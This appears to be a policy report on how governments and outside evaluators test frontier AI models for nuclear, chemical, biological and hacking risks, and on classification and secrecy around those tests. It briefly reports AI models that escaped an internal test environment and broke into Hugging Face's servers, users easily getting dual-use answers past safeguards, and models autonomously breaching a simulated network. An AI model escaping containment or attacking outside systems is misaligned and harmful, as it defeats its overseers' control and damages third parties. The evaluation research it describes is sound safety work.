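OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "tracked" categories of risk, such as biological and chemical weapons, and defines levels of capability in each that require stronger safeguards. It sets no such levels for nuclear and radiological weapons, which it lists as a "research" category. If a model turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI would decide what to do in consultation with the US government, partly because classified information is difficult to handle.

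OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, goes further and states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It has three tiers of risk for weapons of mass destruction, and the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats.

OpenAI also gives nuclear weapons less attention because building one requires much more than knowledge. The deep research system card notes that fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb) is tightly controlled, and that the plants to produce it are expensive and hard to conceal. This is a good argument about terrorists, but it is weaker for governments that already have the material, since they might gain most from help with design.

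OpenAI published the number of experts, their ratings and the topics of its questions, so readers can criticise its method. NNSA could examine the steps that OpenAI could not, but outsiders cannot judge how well it did so.

### Whether a model can reveal secrets it never learned

Anthropic and OpenAI train their commercial models largely on public text and licensed data, which should not include classified weapon designs. The models might therefore seem to contain no nuclear secrets for NNSA to find.

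But people without access to secrets have worked some of them out. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified his work. Howard Morland's *Progressive* article on the hydrogen bomb is another example. A model has been trained on far more physics and engineering than Phillips had read, and it can combine facts from documents that no single person would read together.

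These cases show that the objection is wrong in principle, but they do not show how large the danger is. Phillips produced a paper design, and nobody built a bomb from it. A model might also produce a design that looks convincing but would fail. The best argument for NNSA's tests is that telling the difference requires someone who knows the right answer. Only a person who has seen a secret can tell whether a model has worked it out independently.

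The sceptical view could still be right about the Claude models that NNSA tested. NNSA could have supported the sceptics by announcing that the models gave no meaningful help, or refuted them by announcing the opposite, but weapon-makers would have learned from the second announcement that the models were worth consulting. Publishing only the good results would not solve this problem, because readers would soon learn to take silence to mean a bad result.

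### Whether an AI's answer can be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton, argue that the "born secret" rule also applies to the output of AI models. On their reading, a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources.

They think the developer would then have a "high chance" of being liable. The law makes it a crime to communicate or receive Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A chatbot's maker does not intend such injury, so a criminal case would depend on what the maker had reason to believe.

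In the *Progressive* case, the judge inferred the publisher's reason to believe largely from the danger of the information itself. A court could reason the same way about a developer, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that the company's own public warnings about nuclear risk might count against it. This would discourage companies from testing their models and publishing worrying results, because doing so would give prosecutors more evidence than not testing at all.

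Zhang and Henderson's estimate of the chance of liability seems too high given the precedent they have. The *Progressive* ruling was only a preliminary injunction and, as they acknowledge, does not bind other courts. It also concerned a finished article that an author and an editor had read and meant to publish. A chatbot's developer usually does not know what the model will write, and cannot tell a correct design from a mistaken one without access to the secret. The government would have an easier case if it had warned the developer about a particular kind of answer and the developer had done nothing.

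The government has powers besides criminal prosecution. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Act, and the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. The government could use these powers to test a model without the developer's agreement, whereas NNSA's work with Anthropic was voluntary.

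A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, may raise a harder problem. If users can reach a model only through the company's servers, the company can filter its answers, so Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the answers might be "born secret". No filter is reliable once anyone can download the weights, and the weights themselves might be Restricted Data if someone could extract nuclear secrets from them. Everyone with a copy would then hold classified information without knowing it, and the government could not recall the copies.

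This uncertainty discourages outside evaluators. The more dangerous detail a test draws out, the greater the legal risk of keeping or sharing the transcript, even though an evaluator trying to prevent misuse has no intent to injure anyone and asking a question is very different from publishing a bomb design. A careful evaluator would avoid weapon design and instead test subjects such as the theft of radioactive sources.

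Zhang and Henderson ask the government to say when a model raises these questions and to tell developers how to test for it. They note that private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies but leave smaller ones without a clear route. They also think the Atomic Energy Act might override state laws on nuclear information, including parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes. If so, a state could not easily fill the gap by requiring its own nuclear tests.

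Both authors also doubt whether restricting information is still the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary users can get a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. NNSA's tests would then be less important as a barrier, but governments would still need them to know whether ordinary users can reconstruct secrets this way.

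### The 2026 dispute and the risk of having one tester

NNSA's work with Anthropic depended on good relations between the company and the government, which broke down in February 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

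The order reached the nuclear laboratories. *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) reported that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees. In March, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

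It is unclear whether this review ended the nuclear tests, which the spokesperson's statement did not mention. Taken literally, an order to stop using a product also prohibits testing it, because testers have to run it. This would be perverse, since the tests protect the public from a model that anyone can use, whether or not the government buys it.

The order did not end all joint work on classified systems. In June, Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used one of Anthropic's models to look for weaknesses in highly secure government computers. This shows that an exception was possible, but the exercise concerned hacking and ran through a separate programme, so it does not show that NNSA received one.

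NNSA has meanwhile improved its computing systems for classified data. On June 30, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with AWS, that connects its laboratories, plants and other sites. It is the first cloud authorised across the agency to process data up to the Secret/Restricted Data level. Its first AI work will be for the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up scientific research with AI.

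The announcement does not mention tests of commercial models, although the system looks suitable for them. Specialists at several sites could test a single copy of a model installed there. Tests using Top Secret information would still need a different system, such as the environment in which NNSA first tested Claude.

The Energy Department also has interests in the companies it tests. Before the dispute, its laboratories used Claude, and Anthropic had joined the Genesis Mission as a partner. A department that relies on a company's product may be reluctant to find it dangerous. After the dispute, officials might instead welcome a bad result. Either suspicion can do harm even if it is false, because outsiders cannot examine the tests to dispel it.

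A developer that distrusts NNSA cannot hire another evaluator, as it could for ordinary software tests, because the Energy Department controls access to the weapon designs needed to check the answers. The developer also could not publish the evidence in its own defence. The national laboratories, which contractors run for the department, could check one another's work, and this would help to catch technical mistakes. It would not help if the department stopped the tests, since the laboratories depend on it for both the work and the secrets.

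Some of the protection can outlast a dispute. Anthropic runs the nuclear classifier on its own systems and can continue without NNSA, but the classifier's indicators come from tests of older models and will become less useful if nobody updates them. NNSA can also download and test models with public weights without asking their makers. To test a new model that exists only on a company's servers, NNSA needs a President willing to let it use the model, as well as either the company's cooperation or a legal order.

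## Chemical and biological weapons: tests written by outside experts

Companies and non-profits write many of the tests that measure what AI models know about chemical and biological weapons. No American law makes this knowledge "born secret", as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons design. A chemist outside government can therefore write a hard question about laboratory methods, grade the answers and publish the scores without Energy Department review.

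Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but biological threats start from natural substances and common laboratory equipment, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Skill is one of the main barriers left, so evaluators want to know whether an AI model can supply it.

### DualChem, a chemistry test built with the government

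In October 2026, Scale AI, the data company that recruited nuclear experts for OpenAI, announced a chemistry test called DualChem. It is the first result of a research agreement Scale signed in February 2025 with the government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI. Scale asked the government which national security field to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

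The name DualChem refers to "dual-use" knowledge, which can serve both legitimate research and harm. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), specialists from CAISSI and elsewhere in government advised on the scope of the test and how to sort questions into topics. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, then wrote 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The topics include molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management.

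The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because a graduate student and a would-be poisoner could ask the same thing. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, gave FedScoop the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, a process that is similar whether the protein is useful or harmful.

Scale ran the test on more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also gave dual-use chemistry tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one.

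The models often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway. Sehwag and colleagues expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. When asked to rate how serious the risk was, the models agreed only weakly with human experts.

Answering a flagged question can be the right choice, since most people who ask about purification have a good reason, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists. The lack of a link between risk and refusal is more worrying, because it suggests that a developer could make a model better at identifying dangerous questions without making it more likely to refuse them.

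Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. But the questions are not classified, so Scale can send them to models on ordinary commercial servers and show them to any reviewer it trusts, with or without a clearance.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He added that Scale could build similar tests in any other field the government cared about, which would bring the company more work.

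### Biology questions and their limits

Developers often use biology tests that outsiders wrote. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, uses 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice test based on the work of academic and professional experts. Meta's model got 78.1% of the biology questions and 64.6% of the chemistry questions right. The best of three other models with public weights got 86.4% and 76.5%. This comparison helps a company decide whether its release would add to what people can already download, but it does not show whether any of the four models is dangerous.

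The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is harder. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions on laboratory methods and working out why an experiment failed. Of these, 172 need images, so a developer testing only text can use the other 107. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so uncleared people can handle it more safely. As a result, it also covers skills an attacker would need without covering an attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* accepts this limit and describes the result as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

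Beam's developer also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. That selection is a threat model based on a well-informed guess about which pathogens an attacker would choose.

*SciHazard* (2026) criticises most existing tests of hazardous science for measuring factual recall instead of realistic misuse. It also finds that automated markers lack the expertise to judge technical answers and tend to rely on superficial cues. Its own test covers 12 disciplines and follows misuse through all its stages. This should make the questions more realistic, but the misuse scenarios are still imagined by people without access to classified intelligence.

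### What people achieved with a model's help

A model's own score is weak evidence of what a person could do with it, so some evaluators run trials that compare people with and without a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers at Scale and SecureBio gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models. The hardest problems took up to 13 hours.

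*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. Models working alone often did better than assisted novices, so the novices were not getting everything they could from them. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

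A trial in a real laboratory did not support what these results suggest on their own, that a model can turn a beginner into something like a virologist. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a virus common in gene therapy research. A randomly chosen half of the participants could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

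Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. But the models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through most procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

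Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if models doubled the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have released far stronger ones since.

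Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, ran a smaller pilot with ten of its own employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked them to put a gene into bacteria and produce a harmless precursor of insulin. OpenAI provided its o1 model and some technical advice, and Los Alamos paid for the study.

Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three with only the internet had finished. The groups were too small to show whether the model helped, and experts had also assisted participants who got stuck. The pilot was more useful for showing how models fail in a laboratory. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red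 button on equipment that didn't have one.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result without a model | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag | Chemistry graduates | Dual-use chemistry questions | About 32% correct | About 48% correct |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% average score | 27.7% average score |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |
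| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees | Producing a harmless protein | 3 of 5 finished | 4 of 5 finished |

The written tests show much larger gains than the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also finds mixed evidence that models help with laboratory tasks, and treats practical skill as a significant barrier for non-experts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned the government in 2024 that people easily read too much into such results. An outside evaluator can correct much of this error by running better experiments, without access to classified information.

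### Who needed a clearance

The published accounts of DualChem and the two laboratory studies mention no clearance requirement for the people who wrote, took or marked the tests. There was little reason for one, since the work relied on ordinary science and the laboratory tasks used harmless products. Some of the Los Alamos volunteers may have held clearances for their usual jobs, but the experiment did not depend on those clearances.

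The government specialists who advised on DualChem are the most likely to have used classified knowledge. They could have used it to choose chemistry or suggest topics without telling Scale why a topic mattered. A list of broad topics reveals very little, like the list of warning signs that NNSA gave Anthropic. This is only a possibility, since neither partner has said that classified information influenced the choice.

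Hong and colleagues instead consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. A board like this can stop an evaluator from publishing something obviously dangerous, but it would be less reliable if the danger depended on a secret that none of its members knew or could reveal.

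Outside evaluators may also struggle to tell when their findings have become too sensitive to share. In a 2024 report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) called for "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters", according to FedScoop. If federal agencies needed such guidance, a private laboratory would have had even less basis for judging what was too sensitive to share.

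### How threat information changes a score

The secrets in this field are mostly about particular people and places: what a group intends to do, which step is holding it back, and which defences it could get past. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, the head of that office declined to say much about where the threats were, to avoid giving away "too many secrets", but said openly that some AI models already contained chemical and biological formulas.

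Some weaknesses in defences are public too. *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that a federal programme for checking chemical plant workers for terrorist links ended in 2023, and that plants cannot consult the watchlist themselves. An agency would have more reason to keep secret which plants were most exposed, or whether anyone had tried to exploit the gap.

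As in the cake example, this knowledge can change what a score means even when the questions stay the same. Suppose a test has five equal parts, one for each stage of a project, and two models take it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first four stages | 80% | 60% |
| Fifth stage | 15% | 95% |
| Overall score | 67% | 67% |

An outside evaluator would rank the models equally, or might worry more about Model A because it does well on four of the five stages. An official who knew that a group had completed the first four stages and was stuck on the fifth would worry much more about Model B. If the group were stuck on the first stage, Model A would be more useful to it. The official could make these judgments from the scores for each stage, without any new test questions.

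Outside evaluators can therefore help cleared officials by reporting results in detail. The officials can find the result that matters without revealing which one it is, and the evaluators need no clearance. But a detailed public table would also show attackers which model to consult for each stage, so it may be safer to publish only the overall score and give the rest to the government.

The risk also depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring what a model adds to the tools an actor already has, and which bottleneck it removes. The trial by Hong and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but offers very little reassurance about a group with a trained biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in a neighbouring field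 may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. It adds that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable, so a group with good programmers might get more help than a test of the model alone would suggest.

Threat information would also help in designing laboratory trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that "uplift", the extra ability a model gives someone, has a clear meaning only once the evaluator has described the attacker, including their motives and resources. A lone beginner might succeed just by finishing a procedure with limited supplies, while another attacker might need to produce a certain amount.

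They suggest basing the number of participants on how persistent the attacker is. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, at least 100 people should try the task with the model. An outside evaluator has to guess that percentage, but an intelligence service that had watched a group fail repeatedly could estimate it better.

Classified information would sometimes change the test questions too. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. If a real group was stuck on one of those steps, reanalyzing the study's data would not show whether a model could help, and someone would have to design a new test.

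Intelligence services may know about an organised group but not about a student who starts experimenting alone. A test that relied heavily on known groups could miss that student, whereas broad tests based on public knowledge cover many possible attackers. Classified threat information is therefore better used to interpret outside tests than to replace them.

### The 2024 plan for classified tests

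NSM-25, the White House memorandum of October 2024, called for a roadmap towards classified tests of chemical and biological risks from AI. The agencies writing the roadmap had to consider which tests to prioritize, how large they should be, how to protect sensitive information and how to sustain the work. The memorandum also called for a pilot project at the Energy Department to provide the experts and facilities to run such tests.

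Under the memorandum, DHS's continuing role was to provide threat information, judge whether proposed tests were feasible, help interpret the results and advise other agencies on reducing the risks. This role reflected the need for someone with access to intelligence to explain scores in this field, even when another agency had run the test.

The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody "misconstrued" the tests as "offensive capability development". This misunderstanding is less of a concern with nuclear weapons, because the United States openly possesses them. It has given up biological and chemical weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Both treaties ban developing such weapons but allow defensive work, so a project's legality depends partly on its purpose.

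Outsiders cannot easily see that purpose. A government that only wants to test a chatbot might bring together specialists, ask them to identify the best route to a biological weapon, have volunteers practise some of the steps and classify the results. A foreign intelligence service could reasonably suspect a weapons programme, and a hostile government might use the project as an excuse to start its own.

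Secrecy makes such suspicions harder to dispel. The Los Alamos pilot is easy to defend because anyone can read what the volunteers did and see that the product was harmless. In classified work, a government could likewise publish the laboratory procedure and keep only the threat information and scoring secret. This would not work for a realistic simulation of a whole attack, because the procedure would be too dangerous to publish. That is a strong reason to keep classified tests in this field few and narrow.

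The roadmap and the pilot project were due by July 2025, but there appears to be no public record that the agencies delivered either. They could have finished the roadmap without publishing it, because it was meant for the President's national security adviser. Los Alamos published its study in December 2025, but nothing in it suggests that it was the planned pilot. The laboratory paid for it from its own research programme and a fellowship.

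President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, ending the instructions behind both projects, and the public text of its replacement, NSPM-11, contains no replacement for them. DHS specialists may still help interpret results such as DualChem's through CAISSI's TRAINS taskforce, but no public presidential document now requires them to.

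## Hacking: the National Security Agency's classified benchmark

Much of the knowledge needed to build a hacking test is public, as it is in chemistry. Security researchers publish the software flaws they find, and anyone with a few computers can build a practice network and attack it. Private firms already test AI models' hacking skills and publish the scores. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless chose to classify its own benchmark.

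### How the review works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 required the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to set up, within 60 days, a review of AI models with advanced hacking skills. The order gave Commerce, which had led the unclassified hacking tests under President Biden's memorandum, only a consulting role.

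The review works as follows:

1. The departments build and maintain a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models' hacking skills.
2. They choose a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House), the President's science adviser and the head of CISA.
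4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose these "trusted partners", who receive the model before the public does and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's period of access. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have a model before everyone else, so a public release could be delayed by much more than a month.

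The order does not define "covered frontier model", and the threshold is secret, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model is close to the threshold. Companies wanted to know this early, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer can find out only by asking the government, which means telling it about an unreleased model.

The order says agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This is the only provision that could include outside evaluators, and the order does not define "researchers". It is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Most commentators take this to mean the decision on whether a model is covered, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, read it in a letter as giving the director control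 over sharing too (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On either reading, the ordinary clearance rules still apply, so an uncleared evaluator could receive only an unclassified summary.

The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. A White House post quoted by PBS said "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and warned that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

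Developers may not feel free to decline. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive that led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit over the review, describes these events and adds that OpenAI agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. Although Commerce acted under a different power from the one in the order, developers deciding whether to volunteer would have noticed the directive.

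### What officials classified and what they merely withheld

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including a report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Shortly after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross cited national security and told the centre to stop publishing reports on advanced models, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

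Budd objected in his June letter, arguing that published findings help researchers outside the government and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish where possible.

Democrats also objected. In an August letter from the Democratic minority on the House committee on competition with China, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His letter also shows that the halt was incomplete. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws. In October, Scale AI published results from DualChem, the chemistry test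 it had developed with CAISI.

The White House finished the rules for the review by the August 1 deadline but did not release them. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily share material with everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, and on August 4 officials discussed the final version with a larger group of companies.

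The public knows about this framework mainly from people who attended or heard about such meetings. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition clearly. It appears to exclude models with downloadable weights. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's staff face limits on using the model.

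Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to the administration on August 3. They asked which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The request was modest, since agencies routinely separate secret material this way.

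Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records, and sued on September 1. The group did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, which it accepted were classified. The White House science office soon released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, and he learned little beyond the names of two officials who had joined the discussions.

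On October 30 the government refused to release the rest, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages:

- the seven-page framework, dated July 31
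- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model

The government relied partly on the national security exemption, which protects properly classified information, to withhold the framework and the correspondence. In August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Both positions could be correct, because general classification rules let senior officials classify a document after someone has requested it. The government also cited other exemptions, including those for confidential business information and internal deliberations, so it might win in court even if a judge rejected the national security claim.

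| Item | Status under the June order | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Classified | Nothing |
| Threshold | Part of the classified process | Nothing |
| Framework for developers | No classification required | Its title, date and length, and press accounts |
| Names of trusted partners | No classification required | No official list |
| CAISI's reports | Not mentioned | Earlier reports and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 |

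The order required classification only for the benchmarking process. Most of what outside evaluators have lost since June was unclassified or began that way, so clearances for their staff would not have helped. An official could have emailed them CAISI's reports without breaking secrecy laws.

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. By late August they had analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and published their finding that some 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators working on this kind of failure cannot know whether the government tests for it, and may duplicate or contradict federal requirements they have never seen.

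### Which reasons for secrecy require classification

Few of the critics want everything published. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. They accepted that he might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts.

Protecting intelligence methods is the best reason to classify a hacking test. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as helping to defend American ones, so it may know of software flaws that nobody has fixed. Suppose it builds a test from 100 flaws, 90 public and 10 known only to the agency. If a model finds one of the 10, the agency learns that other people with access to the model may soon find it too. No outside evaluator could supply this information, but publishing the test question would reveal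 the flaw to attackers.

A test could also reveal what the government can defend against. Hickok, who leads a non-profit on AI policy, opposes much of the order but concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a secret benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the NSA set the threshold at the level where a model could get past the defences on military networks, publishing it would also show an adversary how strong those defences are.

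These arguments justify classifying the ten secret flaws, the scores on them and possibly the threshold. They do not apply to the 90 public flaws, which the agency could put in a separate test with published results. Those results could still reveal something about the secret scores. If the NSA designated a model that scored 40 out of 90 as covered, but not one that scored 60, an outsider could guess that the first had done well on the secret flaws, but would not know which ones it had found.

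Another reason for secrecy is that, as Campus Technology notes, detailed tests of offensive hacking could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. This is a good reason to keep the tasks and the successful attacks private, but a weaker reason to hide overall scores, since anyone can test how well a released model hacks. Defenders such as hospitals and power companies also need the scores to know how quickly to fix their systems.

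The remaining reason is that a published test can end up in a model's training data. The model may then remember the answers and score higher than its skill warrants. The owner can prevent this just by keeping the test private, or "held out". A held-out test can be entirely unclassified, as DualChem is.

| | Held-out test | Classified test |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls access | The owner of the test | The government |
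| Who can see the questions | Anyone the owner trusts, usually under a contract | People with a clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know |
| Where a model can take it | Any server the owner considers safe | An approved classified system |
| Who can release the scores | The owner | Officials with authority over the classified information |
| Consequence of a deliberate leak | Usually a lawsuit | Possibly prison |

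Classification gives test questions better protection against leaks. An evaluator who sends questions to a model on its developer's servers has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. A classified test has to run on an approved government system, so the developer never receives the questions. But a private evaluator could get much the same protection if the developer agreed to provide a copy of the model and the evaluator ran it on an isolated computer that the developer cannot read.

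Evaluators can also keep a test useful by renewing it. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's model by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may have been harder. Either way, evaluators could again use the rebuilt test to tell strong models apart, and software flaws become public fast enough for them to rebuild it often.

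### A hard test with published results

Britain has been more open about some of its hardest hacking tests. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built for testing AI models. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

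Unlike UK AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no planted way in, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. The institute turned off the safeguards on three OpenAI models and told them to break in without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
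| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

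Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but they don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect what the public versions will do with their safeguards on.

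Readers can make these criticisms only because the institute published enough detail about the test. It published the results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of the figures in the table would help someone break into a real network. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their defences immediately, and the published evidence made that warning more persuasive.

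The institute also said that the results supported OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking risk in the company's safety framework. Outsiders can debate whether the models meet that level because OpenAI publishes its definition, but they cannot do the same for the NSA's threshold.

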